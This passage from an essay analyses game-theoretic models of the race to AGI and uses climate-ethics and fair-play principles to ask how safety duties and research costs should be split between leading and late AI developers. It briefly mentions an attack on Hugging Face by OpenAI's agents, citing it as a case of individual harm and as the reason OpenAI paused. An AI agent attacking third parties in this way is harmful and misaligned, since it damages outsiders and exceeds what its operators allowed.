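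*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how the number of companies affects a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In the model, each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. When more companies share the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

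Late entrants may therefore add to the risk just by joining, even if they are as careful as everybody else. This result assumes the industry's total resources stay fixed, but real late entrants often bring new money. Giving each company more resources always speeds up the race, but whether it makes AGI safer or more dangerous depends on the number of companies. According to an explanation published by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three researchers work, more resources may improve safety when there are few competitors.

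With enough competitors, companies keep racing even if they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. A company that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by someone else, so it may as well stay in and try to win. This could explain why some company leaders warn about AI while spending billions to build it, although they may think a catastrophe is less likely than the pessimists do.

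A company that can convincingly commit to going slower may persuade its rivals to slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, a company may support rules for the whole industry for the same reason.

### A leader that waits for its follower

A leading company might slow down even if no law or contract required it. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyzes when this would be profitable. In the model, two companies each choose a development speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and each company's capability is the sum of its past speeds.

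A safety line represents how much capability the world can handle, given the state of safety research and public preparedness. It rises at a steady speed g, between 0 and 1. A disaster can happen only while at least one company is above the line, but it can then happen at any moment and would permanently end both companies' profits. If a company pauses above the line, the danger remains until the line catches up.

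A company's profits grow at a rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at a rate β as its rival's rises. Because α is larger than β, both companies gain when they advance together.

Fudenberg and Koh describe a set of strategies that they call the pacing profile:

- A company that is behind develops at full speed until it catches up.
- The leader chooses its best response to this. When waiting pays, it moves along the safety line, or pauses if it is already above the line.
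- Once the two are level, they move along the safety line together. If they are above it, they pause first, unless safety is so far behind that racing pays better.

The restraint falls on the leader at first, and the follower does not have to slow down until it draws level.

To see when this pays, start with two companies that are level and exactly on the safety line. Suppose that the yearly hazard, which is roughly the chance of a disaster per year, is a constant λ above the line. (In the full model it can also rise as capability gets further ahead of safety.) Let r be the rate at which companies discount future profits. If both companies pace, their profits grow at g(α − β) and there is no danger. A profit that starts at 1 a year is then worth

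pacing = 1 / (r − g(α − β))

If both race, profits grow faster, at α − β, but the companies might lose everything:

racing = 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

Pacing is worth at least as much when the number under its fraction is no larger:

r − g(α − β) ≤ r − (α − β) + λ

The r cancels out, which leaves

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the extra profit growth that the companies get from racing. They should pace if the yearly hazard, λ, is at least that large. If g is 0.5 and α − β is 0.1, they should pace when λ is at least 0.05, or about a 5 per cent chance of disaster each year.

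If the hazard were just under 0.05, both companies would race, and the chance of a disaster within ten years would be nearly 40 per cent. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a company loses only its future profits in a disaster, and they note that companies that also cared about harm to society would be more willing to slow down. A government that counted the harm to everyone else would want both companies to slow down at a much lower hazard.

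If two companies are tied and pacing themselves, one that started racing would gain little, because its rival would start racing too. But racing can also be stable, because a company that expects its rival to race no matter what would only fall behind by slowing down. When λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both pacing and racing are stable, and the model does not determine which will happen. When λ is above (1 − g)α, a leader does better to slow down even if its rival never does.

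The table applies the model's equations to a leader on the safety line, using invented values of 0.5 for g, 0.3 for α, and 0.2 for both β and r. The lead is measured in months or years of full-speed development. The last column covers a separate case in which the two companies start level, but each sees the other's new models only after a delay.

| Yearly hazard above the line | Is pacing stable? | Largest lead at which the leader will wait | Longest delay at which pacing survives |
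|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | No | None | None |
| 0.06 | Yes, but so is racing | 4 months | 8 months |
| 0.10 | Yes, but so is racing | About 2 years | About 4 years |
| 0.16 | Yes, even if the rival always races | Any | Any |

A leader with a bigger lead is less willing to wait, because it has more to lose and the follower takes longer to catch up. Suppose the hazard is 0.10 and the leader is a year ahead. Moving at half speed for two years while the follower catches up is worth about 12 per cent more to the leader than racing. But compared with a rule that held both companies to half speed and preserved the gap, waiting makes the leader's future profits worth 16 per cent less and the follower's 30 per cent more. The leader would therefore wait voluntarily but still have reason to think the division unfair.

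In other models, the follower holds back. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that when two states are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. Which side holds back therefore depends partly on the model's assumptions about the rivalry.

The delay matters because a company that hides its progress can build a lead before its rival responds. With a hazard of 0.06, pacing in the example breaks down if new models stay hidden for more than about eight months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, could shorten the delay.

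Faster safety progress also makes restraint more attractive, because it lets companies advance faster without danger. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the hazard at which pacing becomes worthwhile would fall from 0.05 to 0.02. But g is set outside the model and neither company can raise it by funding research, so the model cannot show which of them should pay for that research. Both would benefit from a higher g, so each would prefer the other to fund it, as in the problem of the five developers.

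The model also assumes that a follower adds no danger while it is behind. If late entrants use weaker safeguards than the leaders, as government tests of DeepSeek's models suggest, a leader that waits could let a more dangerous competitor catch up.

### What the companies have promised

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a small lead makes a leader willing to wait, but Anthropic's policy is different. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company had weakened its pause pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

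The difference comes from what the follower is expected to do when it catches up. In the model, the follower then slows down too, so a leader with a small lead gives up little by waiting. Anthropic had no agreement that would make its rivals slow down. If it paused with a small lead, they could overtake it and keep going. A company with a long lead could pause for a while and still be ahead, even if its rivals didn't slow down.

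Fudenberg and Koh show that two companies can sustain pacing if each would race forever once the other stopped pacing. The clause that lets OpenAI relax its requirements in response to a less careful rival looks similar to that threat, but a threat works only if the rival fears the result. A late entrant that saves money by leaving out safeguards probably has little to fear from OpenAI relaxing its own. The clause may protect OpenAI from losing customers, but it could also let the least careful developer lower the standard for others.

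Leading developers sometimes slow down without a promise from their rivals to do the same, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack. But continuing would have been unusually risky for OpenAI itself, so its pause is weak evidence about whether a company would slow down when the danger fell mainly on others.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed "pacing the frontier", or slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the idea. They also cite a July 2026 statement in which 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies urged the US government to support international work on the tools that pacing would need.

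According to the news agency ANI, Amodei's plan had three steps: outside evaluators embedded in the companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. Embedded evaluators could make hidden sprints harder, which would help according to the model. But a company can accept evaluators and still develop at full speed, so the pledges require much less sacrifice than an agreement on pace would.

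Coordination on pace would also require late entrants to take part. A uniform speed limit would make them slow down while they were still behind, so the early developers would keep their lead. Under the pacing profile, late entrants could sign up immediately and continue at full speed, but they would have to stop racing once they caught up. The early developers would take the greater risk, because they would have to slow down first and trust the late entrants to keep the agreement later.

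## Are compute-threshold duties fair to the early developers?

Suppose a leader earning $20 billion a year trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. A year later, two followers match it with 5 × 10^25 FLOP each, which is possible if the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year. One follower earns $800 million a year. The other earns $10 million and has spent most of its investors' money on training. All three models have the same dangerous capabilities, but in California the leader has to publish a safety framework and report on catastrophic risks, while the followers have no duties. In Europe all three would have the strictest duties, so the leader's complaint of unfairness is mainly about American law.

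The leader can also complain that it paid to work out how to comply, while the followers can copy its decisions about which dangers to test for, how to test for them and which results should stop a release.

The leader's last complaint is that its followers keep training while it tests its model and repairs faults. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, note that the gap between leaders and followers could narrow if leading developers put safety ahead of capability. A follower that the law doesn't slow down could then take the leader's customers.

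These complaints fail if there is a good reason to place heavier duties on the leader. Philosophers have long debated a similar question about how countries that industrialised early and those industrialising now should share the burden of climate change. In that debate, critics usually blame the early countries because their emissions did much of the damage, whereas in AI the early developers are the ones complaining that they bear too much of the burden.

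### Three principles from climate ethics

*Allocating the Burdens of Climate Action* lists three principles on which climate ethicists have largely converged:

- **Polluter pays:** those who caused the problem pay in proportion to their contribution.
- **Ability to pay:** the wealthy pay in proportion to their wealth.
- **Beneficiary pays:** those who gained from the activities that caused the problem pay in proportion to their gain.

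In *Global environment and international inequality*, Shue (1999) compares the polluter-pays principle to parents teaching children to clean up their own mess. In his version, anyone who gained an unfair advantage by imposing costs on others without their consent should carry extra burdens at least as large as that advantage.

In AI, the equivalent of pollution is the risk that a model imposes on people who never agreed to it. If the leader's and the followers' models have the same capabilities, safeguards and number of users, they impose about the same risk, however much compute each one took to train. The polluter-pays principle therefore supports the leader's complaint about unequal duties. But it does not always imply equal burdens, because a leader with 100 million users probably adds more risk than a follower with one million, even if their models are identical.

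Caney (2005), in *Cosmopolitan Justice, Responsibility, and Global Climate Change*, separates two versions of the polluter-pays principle. In the individual version, a polluter pays for the harm that its own act caused. In the group version, polluters pay for the harm they have caused together, each in proportion to its contribution. The individual version fits an incident like the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, but the group version fits most of the safety burden, because society needs tests, research and public defences against what many companies are building.

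Caney also points out that the polluter-pays principle is incomplete without an account of how much each party is entitled to emit. There is no agreement on how much risk an AI developer may impose on the public. A compute threshold serves as a rough allowance, but it measures the computation used to train a model rather than how dangerous the model is.

Polluters may say they didn't know their emissions were harmful. Caney thinks it harsh to make them pay if they could not have known. Shue replies that ignorance rules out punishment but not responsibility, because someone who breaks something by accident and expects others to clear it up is treating them as servants. In *Climate change and the duties of the advantaged*, Caney (2010) considers a compromise in which polluters who didn't know pay only if they benefited from the harmful activity.

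Leading AI developers know about the general danger, since they publish warnings about it, but they may not know what a particular new model can do. A developer that follows a year later has less excuse for not knowing, because it can read the leader's test results. So if ignorance reduces any developer's share of the safety burden, it should reduce the leader's.

The ability-to-pay principle treats followers differently depending on their resources. Shue imagines three people with yearly incomes of $9,000, $3,000 and $900. If each gives up a third, the first two keep $6,000 and $2,000, but the poorest is left with $600, less than the $750 they need to survive. Shue concludes that those with more should normally contribute at a higher rate. He allows for exceptions because very steep rates might discourage people from producing anything extra.

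The fixed cost of designing a safety test burdens poor developers even more than a flat rate would. A $5 million testing programme would cost the leader 0.025 per cent of its yearly revenue, the rich follower 0.6 per cent and the poor follower 50 per cent.

California's $500 million revenue test is an ability-to-pay rule, but it never reaches the rich follower, whose model is below the compute threshold.

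Shue adds a guaranteed minimum, under which people who lack the essentials of a decent life should not have to make sacrifices for a common effort. This principle does not apply well to companies, because a poor country may need to burn coal to keep its people fed and housed, whereas a poor AI company can decide not to release a dangerous model. Poverty is a good reason to give the company free tests or a smaller share of research costs, but not to let it release a dangerous model without safeguards.

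The beneficiary-pays principle can assign duties to companies that did not create the problem. Under Caney's definition, it applies to anyone who has become better off through a policy that others pursued and that harmed third parties. Those who benefited must avoid pursuing the same policy, help the people it harmed, or both. For an AI company, the relevant benefit is its gain from risky AI development generally, such as the chance to sell in a market that earlier products created. Whether a company owes something for using others' safety research is a separate question.

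The leader has probably gained most from risky development, although some leaders may be losing money despite their revenue. The rich follower has also gained, but the poor follower has gained little so far.

*Give it up for climate change* (Page 2012) defends the beneficiary-pays principle, but Caney raises a puzzle about it. Industrialisation changed who met whom and when they had children, so most people alive today would not exist without it, and we can't say it made them better off than they would otherwise have been. The puzzle matters less for AI. A company founded during the AI boom might not exist without the boom, but its founders and investors would, and they can compare what they have now with what they would have had.

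| Principle or rule | Leader | Rich follower | Poor follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polluter pays | Pays for the risk its model adds | Pays the same for the same risk | Pays the same for the same risk |
| Ability to pay | Pays most | Pays a substantial share | Pays little or nothing |
| Beneficiary pays | Probably pays most | Pays in line with its gains | Pays little until it profits |
| California's law | All duties | No duties | No duties |

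None of the principles fully exempts the rich follower. They give different results for the poor follower, which resembles Caney's case of a poor country with high emissions. This follower owes a lot under the polluter-pays principle and little under the ability-to-pay principle. Caney also describes the opposite case, a country that became rich without polluting. The nearest match in AI would be a wealthy developer whose models add very little risk.

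Caney himself combines two of the principles. Those who exceed their fair share of emissions must compensate others. The most advantaged must cover the harm left over when the polluters are dead, were blamelessly ignorant or refuse to pay. The most advantaged must also set up institutions that make it harder for others to evade their duties in future.

Caney accepts that this arrangement can be unfair to wealthy parties that have already done their part, but argues that the alternatives are worse, since either the poor would have to pay or nobody would protect the victims. Those who have done their duty should take their complaint to those who have not. An early developer that pays more because followers evade their share therefore has a good case for making the followers pay, but not for dropping its own safeguards.

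### Why being first might bring extra duties

The first model with a new capability brings risks that nobody has measured. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its model Claude Mythos Preview discovered thousands of high-severity software vulnerabilities in 2026, including some in every major operating system and browser. Tests of weaker models could not have shown in advance how many it would find. Only the developer, and any testers it gives access to, can find out what such a model can do before it is released.

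Caney borrows an example from the philosopher Peter Singer to show that someone can have a duty to help without being to blame. A passer-by who finds a child face down in a puddle has to help, even if someone else pushed the child in. A developer that holds the only copy of a dangerous model is also the one in a position to act, and its duty is stronger than the passer-by's because it built the model.

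Pilz and colleagues explain why the same few developers tend to be in this position. Better chips and methods have two effects. The *access effect* lets more developers reach an existing capability as its price falls. For example, training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 in 2021. The *performance effect* lets a developer get a better model for the same money. A small developer can use the improvements to match last year's best model, while the biggest spenders use them to build something new.

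Pilz and colleagues argue that the developers who spend the most usually discover dangerous capabilities first, and that these capabilities then spread. They call the time between discovery and the arrival of malicious or irresponsible users the *critical period*. Governments can use this period to prepare, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA or contracting leading developers to build defensive tools. They can't prepare for a danger they don't know about, so Pilz and colleagues want governments to require large developers to test for such dangers and share what they find.

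This is a good reason to put the duty to look for new dangers on the leaders, but the argument is based on a conceptual model rather than data. It assumes that compute largely determines what a model can do. Pilz and colleagues mention AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as an exception. It took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, and similar tools might one day help someone design a biological weapon. A duty that applies only to the largest training runs would miss that danger. Leaders can also overlook dangers in their own models until many people are using them.

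Even if the argument is right, it does not justify exempting an equally capable follower from every duty, because the follower's model still needs its own safeguards.

Being first also brings money. When better methods first make a new capability possible, the few companies able to use it may face little competition for a while. They may keep their customers even after losing the technical lead. Pilz and colleagues give the example of Google building its chatbot into its search engine and office software, which makes switching to a rival less convenient. A company earning $20 billion a year would gain $100 million if a six-month lead raised its revenue by 1 per cent over those months, and that might pay for a lot of testing. But nobody has measured this gain, and it may be small when several leading labs release similar models within weeks of each other.

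Early developers also influence the rules. Anthropic supported the recent state laws that require companies to publish their safety practices. It already had a safety framework, so these laws required less new work from it than from a company without one. Its proposal for a federal law would give developers a way to report "distillation attacks" to a government agency. There are security reasons for this, but it might also help leading developers stop rivals from training on their models' outputs.

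A company's influence over the rules does not prove that the rules favour it, and Anthropic's proposal would bind Anthropic more tightly than the state laws do. But a company that helped write a rule has a weaker complaint about the burden than one that had no say. Blomquist and colleagues add that broad cooperation on AI safety must not reduce the accountability of leading developers, because those developers have disproportionate power over how the technology develops.

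### One moment or two

The complaint about unequal duties mixes two comparisons. One is between developers at the same time, such as a leader and a follower that offer equally capable models today. The other is between equally capable models released at different times, such as the leader's model at release and the follower's model a year later.

Both models face the same public defences at any given time. If they have similar safeguards and numbers of users, they pose similar risks, and their developers should have similar duties. The leader's greater use of compute is not a reason to treat its model as more dangerous.

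Defences may improve between the leader's launch and the follower's. The follower can then fairly owe less than the leader owed a year earlier, just as a doctor may need fewer precautions against a disease once most people have been vaccinated. But better defences also make the leader's old model less dangerous, so if they justify lighter duties for the follower, they justify lighter duties for that model too. A fixed compute threshold does not lighten the leader's duties in this way. The EU's longer deadline for earlier models does help early developers, but it depends on the launch date, not on whether the danger has fallen.

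To see how much time can matter, give the capability a danger score of 100 when it first appears, before anyone has defences or safeguards. Then

danger left = 100 × (1 − d) × (1 − s)

where d is the share of the danger that public defences remove and s is the share of the remainder that the developer's safeguards stop. The table uses invented values. It assumes that defences against cyberattacks improve quickly, that defences against engineered diseases improve slowly, and that all the models have equally many users.

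| Model | d | s | Danger left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's, at first release | 0 | 0.9 | 10 |
| Follower's a year later, cyberattacks | 0.8 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Follower's a year later, engineered diseases | 0.1 | 0.5 | 45 |
| Follower's with open weights, cyberattacks | 0.8 | 0 | 20 |
| Follower's with open weights, engineered diseases | 0.1 | 0 | 90 |

In the cyber example, the follower arrives after defences exist. Its safeguards stop only half of the remaining danger, but its model is no more dangerous than the leader's was at first release. The follower could fairly have lighter duties than the leader had, but it would still need some, because without safeguards its model would leave twice as much danger.

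For engineered diseases, the year has made little difference. The follower's model leaves more than four times as much danger as the leader's did, and the follower would need safeguards as good as the leader's to reduce that danger to 9.

Late entrants can be asked to do less research into a capability as time passes, because others have already done it. But the passage of time can justify weaker safeguards only where defences have improved. A compute threshold doesn't take account of whether they have, since it exempts developers of models trained with little compute from the same duties whether the danger comes from software flaws or biological viruses.

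For a follower that publishes its weights, the table shows the worst case, in which somebody trains the safeguards out of the model soon after release. The follower's model then poses twice the danger of cyberattacks that the leader's did, and nine times the danger of engineered diseases. Releasing the weights soon after the leader's discovery can also end the critical period, as Pilz and colleagues call it, before governments and companies have prepared.

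The three principles disagree sharply when a developer gives away a sufficiently dangerous model, though most models are not that dangerous. The developer may earn almost nothing from the model, so it would owe little under beneficiary pays. If it is also poor, it would owe little under ability to pay. It would owe the most under polluter pays, although people who removed the model's safeguards would share the responsibility.

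The polluter-pays principle seems the best guide here, but only if the duty applies before release, because a small company could not pay for a catastrophe afterwards. The developer should have to test for the most serious dangers before releasing a model's weights, with financial help if it needs it, and keep the weights private if it finds one.

### Which complaints survive

Leaders can still fairly complain about unequal duties when the followers are rich. American law could justify asking rich followers to do less research where the leaders have already investigated a danger, but it could not justify exempting them from safeguards as well. Leaders can also complain when poor followers lack safeguards, but they have little reason to complain that those followers pay less for research.

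The complaint about copied methods is weaker. The compute threshold did not cause the copying, because followers would still copy the leader's methods if the law covered everyone. The leader also gains revenue and influence from being first. It may deserve a contribution toward its costs if they exceed those gains, but companies don't publish the figures needed to check this.

The complaint about lost time is weak under California's current law. Writing frameworks and reports takes staff time but rarely needs to delay a release, and the leader's closest rivals mostly have the same duties. Much of the delay in 2026 came from the companies' own decisions to stop and investigate.

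The fairness objection would be much stronger under the FRONTIER Act. The Secretary of Commerce's emergency power to suspend a model would cover the leader, but not a follower that had independently trained an equally dangerous model with less than 10^26 FLOP. A suspended leader would lose its sales while the public remained exposed to the same danger from the follower's model.

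## Does benefiting from others' safety research create a duty to contribute?

A late entrant that uses Anthropic's published training methods, or runs a virology test that the AI Safety Fund supported, gains from research it did not pay for. The beneficiary-pays principle does not settle whether the entrant owes anyone for this help. Philosophers discuss such debts under the fair-play principle, which says that those who benefit from a cooperative scheme should bear their share of its burdens.

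### Hart's version and Rawls's

*The Principle of Fair Play* (Simmons, 1979) credits the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart with the first concise statement of the principle of fair play, in 1955. In Hart's version, when several people run a joint enterprise under rules that limit what each of them may do, those who have followed the rules have a right to the same from everyone who has benefited, even if nobody promised anything. *Hart on Natural Rights*, a set of Pomona College course notes, explains that for Hart these duties restore equal freedom, because people who follow the rules have given up some freedom that those who benefit without following them have kept.

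The political philosopher John Rawls set more conditions in 1964:

- The scheme is just and benefits the people in it.
- It works only if everyone, or nearly everyone, cooperates.
- Cooperating takes some sacrifice, or at least limits a person's liberty.
- Someone who does not cooperate can still get the benefits.
- The person has accepted the benefits.

Hart required only that the person had benefited, so acceptance is an important addition.

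Most safety research would not meet Rawls's requirement of near-universal cooperation, because a few companies publish most of it and the others can still use the results. Restraint, such as a pause, fits the requirement better, since one major developer can defeat a pause by ignoring it.

Simmons would drop this requirement. He imagines a neighbourhood that protects its water pressure by banning lawn watering in the evening, even though the pressure would hold if half the residents watered. He argues that a resident who breaks the ban still takes unfair advantage of those who obey it. Simmons also drops the requirement that the scheme be just, because even members of a criminal conspiracy can treat each other unfairly.

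### Benefits that nobody asked for

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) rejects the principle. He imagines a neighbourhood of 365 adults where some residents find a public address system and decide to use it for entertainment. They assign each resident one day a year to play records, read the news and tell stories. One resident has sometimes opened a window to listen and enjoyed it. After 138 days, it is his turn. Nozick thinks the resident has no duty to take it, because he might prefer having no broadcasts at all to giving up a day for them.

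If receiving a benefit created a duty to contribute, people could impose obligations on others by giving them things they never requested. Nozick compares this to throwing books into people's houses and demanding payment. He adds that the demand would be even less justified if throwing books were also the thrower's best way of getting exercise. Leading AI developers similarly benefit from some of their own research. OpenAI and Anthropic would have wanted human feedback methods for their own chatbots even if no rival had copied them.

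Nozick considers adding a condition that each person's benefit from the scheme must outweigh the burden of doing their share. He still objects that the person who gains least might have to do as much as everyone else. He adds that someone might want the group to do something different, and supporting the existing scheme would make it harder to change. In *Fairness, Individuality, and Free Riding*, Morgan-Knapp (2022) raises a related worry that duties to contribute can force people to conform to conventional practices. A developer with an unusual approach to safety might reasonably object to funding the leaders' approach, though it would still need evidence that its own worked.

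### When a benefit creates a debt

Simmons replies that the people in these examples have only received a benefit, whereas Rawls's principle applies to people who have accepted one. To accept a benefit, a person must either try to get it and succeed, or take it willingly and knowingly.

In Simmons's example, a neighbourhood's tap water turns yellow and tastes bad, so the residents vote to dig a well. One resident, Jones, angrily refuses to take part. Once the others have dug and paid for the well, he goes out every night to take water from it, knowing that nobody will miss it. Jones never consented to the scheme, but he owes his share because he went out of his way to take the benefit.

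Simmons calls benefits like the well "readily available", because people can easily avoid them. Police patrols provide an "open" benefit, which people can avoid only by leaving the area. He thinks people seldom accept open benefits, because to accept one they would have to know that a cooperative scheme provides it and believe it is worth what they must contribute. A published safety method is readily available, since a company has to choose to use it and commit staff and computing power to it, while a lower risk of AI catastrophe is an open benefit.

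Critics of the acceptance test think it excuses too many people. *Moral Free Riding* (Cullity 1995) describes a lake where pollution from fishing boats has started to affect the catch. Every fisherman but one agrees to stop polluting and help pay for the clean-up. The last one does neither and says he never chose the benefit. Cullity thinks this is unfair, even though the fisherman had no way to refuse cleaner water.

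A principle that covers the fisherman must also exclude Nozick's reluctant broadcaster. Richard Arneson proposed one in a 1982 paper that Cullity quotes. It applies to goods from which nobody can be excluded, provided that the scheme benefits each person more than it burdens them and divides the burdens fairly. People must either have accepted the good or have had no choice about receiving it, as with clean air. It must also be impractical to get people to contribute by offering them private rewards. Companies already have private reasons to do some safety research, so under Arneson's principle a duty to contribute would apply mainly to unprofitable work, such as studying the risks from many AI systems interacting.

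Klosko (1987) argues in *Presumptive Benefit, Fairness, and Political Obligation* that a good everyone needs for an acceptable life, such as physical security, can create a duty to contribute even for people who never chose it. The good must be worth the burden of providing it, and the shares must be fair. Neighbourhood broadcasts are not this kind of good, because people can easily live without them.

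By this test, protection from engineered diseases could create a duty to contribute, but a more helpful chatbot could not. Everybody needs that protection, including people who have nothing to do with AI, so Klosko's argument supports paying for this kind of research from taxes at least as strongly as it supports charging late entrants.

Cullity judges whether someone can fairly refuse a demand by asking what would happen if people had to meet every similar one. In one of his examples, elves repair a householder's shoes overnight without being asked and leave a bill. The householder can fairly refuse to pay, because if people had to pay for every unrequested service that was worth its price, commerce would become so inefficient that practically everyone would be poorer. The fisherman can't fairly refuse to do his part, because practically everyone would gain if everyone had to make a fair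 sacrifice to protect a shared livelihood.

Cullity adds two more conditions. The person must still be better off after doing their part than if nobody took part, and must not be refusing as a legitimate moral protest against the scheme.

### Do the conditions fit a late entrant?

Simmons holds that a cooperative scheme exists only where people know they are cooperating and have a common plan or purpose. Most published safety research doesn't come from such a scheme, because companies each choose their own topics and publish when it suits them. The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement is closer to a cooperative scheme, but late entrants outside the Forum don't receive what its members share privately, so they can't owe anything for it.

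Late entrants mostly use papers that researchers have given to everybody. Cullity notes that if free-riding meant simply not paying for what one consumes, anyone who received a gift would be a free rider.

Local customs can require people to pay for something that looks like a gift. In another of Cullity's examples, a newcomer to an area leaves his shoes outside, not knowing that this is how residents ask for repairs, and has to pay when the shoes are repaired. Research customs require people to credit the work they use, but not to pay for it. DeepSeek followed these customs when it cited Anthropic's paper on constitutional AI.

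A company that wanted to charge for a method could keep it secret and sell licences. *Fairness Obligations and Non-acceptance of Benefits* observes that when people can be excluded from a good, it often makes little difference whether a duty comes from fairness or from consent. A late entrant that signed a licence would owe the fee because it had agreed to pay.

Late entrants more clearly meet the acceptance condition. DeepSeek chose to use Anthropic's method, much as Jones chose to walk to the well. The company need not have meant to exploit anybody. Arneson (2011) compares free-riding to taking someone's car without permission, which is wrong whatever the driver's motives. He thinks failing to contribute a fair share can be wrong even if someone doesn't know the relevant facts, although ignorance may reduce the blame. Simmons is more cautious and suggests people may have to know that a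 benefit comes from a cooperative scheme before they owe anything for it.

Using a published method may create a debt even though it takes nothing from the inventor except any customers who switch to an improved rival. Nobody misses the water that Jones takes either, so the lack of a loss doesn't rule out a debt. In Cullity's example, someone who rides public transport without a ticket may harm nobody, but she makes a special case of herself by depending on other passengers to pay while refusing to pay.

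This reasoning counts against owing anything for most published AI research, because other users don't pay for it either. The leading developers built on Google's transformer without paying Google, so a late entrant that uses constitutional AI without paying claims no special privilege. A demand for payment would also fail Cullity's test of what would happen if everyone had to meet similar demands. Every developer would owe fees to many researchers, and the leaders would themselves owe large sums.

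Cullity also excludes benefits that a scheme produces by accident. If the fisherman found treasure inside one of his fish, he would not owe the others a larger share for it. Customers who switch to a late entrant while a leader pauses for safety are a similar windfall, because the leader did not pause in order to give its rivals more business. Improvements to a late entrant's product are harder to classify, because developers often want their safety methods to improve products too.

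Nobody has yet specified late entrants' share of the research burden, so it is impossible to say whether that share is fair. Simmons suggests making each share proportional to the benefit received. Suppose five developers set up a research fund that costs $100 million a year and produces benefits worth $200 million. One of them, a small late entrant, gets $15 million of those benefits. Under an equal split, it would pay $20 million, more than it gains. Under a proportional split, it would pay 7.5 per cent of the cost, or $7.5 million, and end up $7.5 million ahead.

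### Three late entrants

Three invented companies show what follows from these conditions.

*The Contributor* uses published training methods and tests, and also publishes safety research. It owes the people whose work it uses credit and nothing else, so its own papers are not repayment. They should still count toward its share if developers ever set up a joint fund. If it spent $8 million a year on research that the other developers used, it would more than cover a share of $7.5 million. Publishing its weights might count too, if their value to researchers outweighed the risk of misuse.

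*The Copier* uses the same methods and publishes nothing. Like Jones, it has deliberately taken a benefit and given nothing back. But Jones's neighbours dug a well together and split the cost, whereas the Copier benefits from work that separate companies chose to give away. The Copier therefore owes credit but no money, though other researchers may reasonably think it ungenerous.

If developers created a real joint fund, set fair shares and made clear that users should contribute, and the Copier used the results, it would then owe its $7.5 million whether or not it had joined. The other developers would still not be entitled to take the money. Cullity argues that the fishermen in his example should leave any use of force to the police, because practically everyone would be worse off if people enforced their own complaints about fairness.

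*The Bystander* uses no published safety research, but it sells to customers who trust AI products partly because other developers have avoided disasters. Simmons discusses two people in a similar position. Willie lives in a neighbourhood that its residents keep beautiful, but he won't help because he values his free time more. Sam is a salesman who works there all day. Both enjoy the surroundings, but neither has accepted the benefit or joined the scheme. Simmons concludes that Willie, like Sam, has no duty to help.

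By the same reasoning, the Bystander owes nothing for the calm market. Arneson's 1982 principle might require it to contribute if the other developers had a real scheme for keeping the market calm, since the Bystander cannot refuse the benefit. Klosko's principle probably would not, because easy sales are not something everyone needs. The Bystander could still act like Cullity's fisherman, who keeps polluting the lake that the others are trying to clean. The other developers have no good claim to the Bystander's money, but they can fairly expect it not to release a dangerous model that undoes their work.

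| | For past published research | For a fair joint fund | For its own model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor | Credit | Its share, minus what it already contributes | The same safety standard |
| Copier | Credit | Its full share, if it uses the results | The same safety standard |
| Bystander | Nothing | Probably nothing, unless it uses the results | The same safety standard |

### Owing money and owing care

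The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes cases where people should contribute resources from cases where they should accept constraints. Paying for research contributes resources, while meeting a safety standard mostly means accepting a constraint.

A duty to help fund safety research and a duty not to endanger strangers can also have different grounds. Taylor separates duties that people have regardless of any institution from duties that arise only once an institution is providing something. Nobody seems to have a natural duty to make sure that everyone can visit a national park, but people may have to help pay for one that already exists. A duty to help fund safety research would be like the duty to help pay for the park, whereas developers have a duty not to endanger strangers regardless of any institution.

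A developer would have this duty of care even if it were the only developer and had no published research to read, because it owes the duty to the people its model might harm. Other developers can't release it from the duty, and their carelessness doesn't excuse its own.

Even Nozick, who rejects the fair-play principle, allows people to ban acts that put them at serious risk, provided they compensate anyone whom the ban disadvantages compared with the normal situation. Someone with epilepsy who is not allowed to drive should get compensation, because driving is an ordinary part of life. A manufacturer that has to give up a dangerous process should not get compensation if it has other profitable ways to operate.

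A developer with other products to sell is like the manufacturer. A small company that could not afford the required tests and had no other way to make money would have a better claim to receiving help.

This duty of care also limits what leaders can charge for restraint. Armstrong (2015) applies the fair-play principle to rainforest protection and discusses Ecuador's Yasuní National Park, which contains close to 900 million barrels of oil. A country that leaves its oil in the ground gives up income to protect a forest that benefits other countries. A leading developer that delays a release might ask late entrants for money on similar grounds, but if the model was too dangerous to release, the developer already owed the public that delay. Its claim would be better if it had slowed down more than its own model's safety required, as part of an agreement that benefited the others.

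Money is hard to separate from care because research determines what adequate care involves. Nobody could have expected late entrants to run a virology test before somebody wrote one. Suppose making one kind of model safe costs $50 million in research and $5 million to apply the results. The leader spends $55 million, and the late entrant reads the leader's papers and spends $5 million. Both models meet the same standard, but the leader has paid for most of what the late entrant needed to fulfil its own duty to the public. If two neighbours must keep a shared wall standing and one repairs it alone, the other seems to owe half the bill. By that reasoning, the late entrant owes the leader half the research cost, or $25 million.

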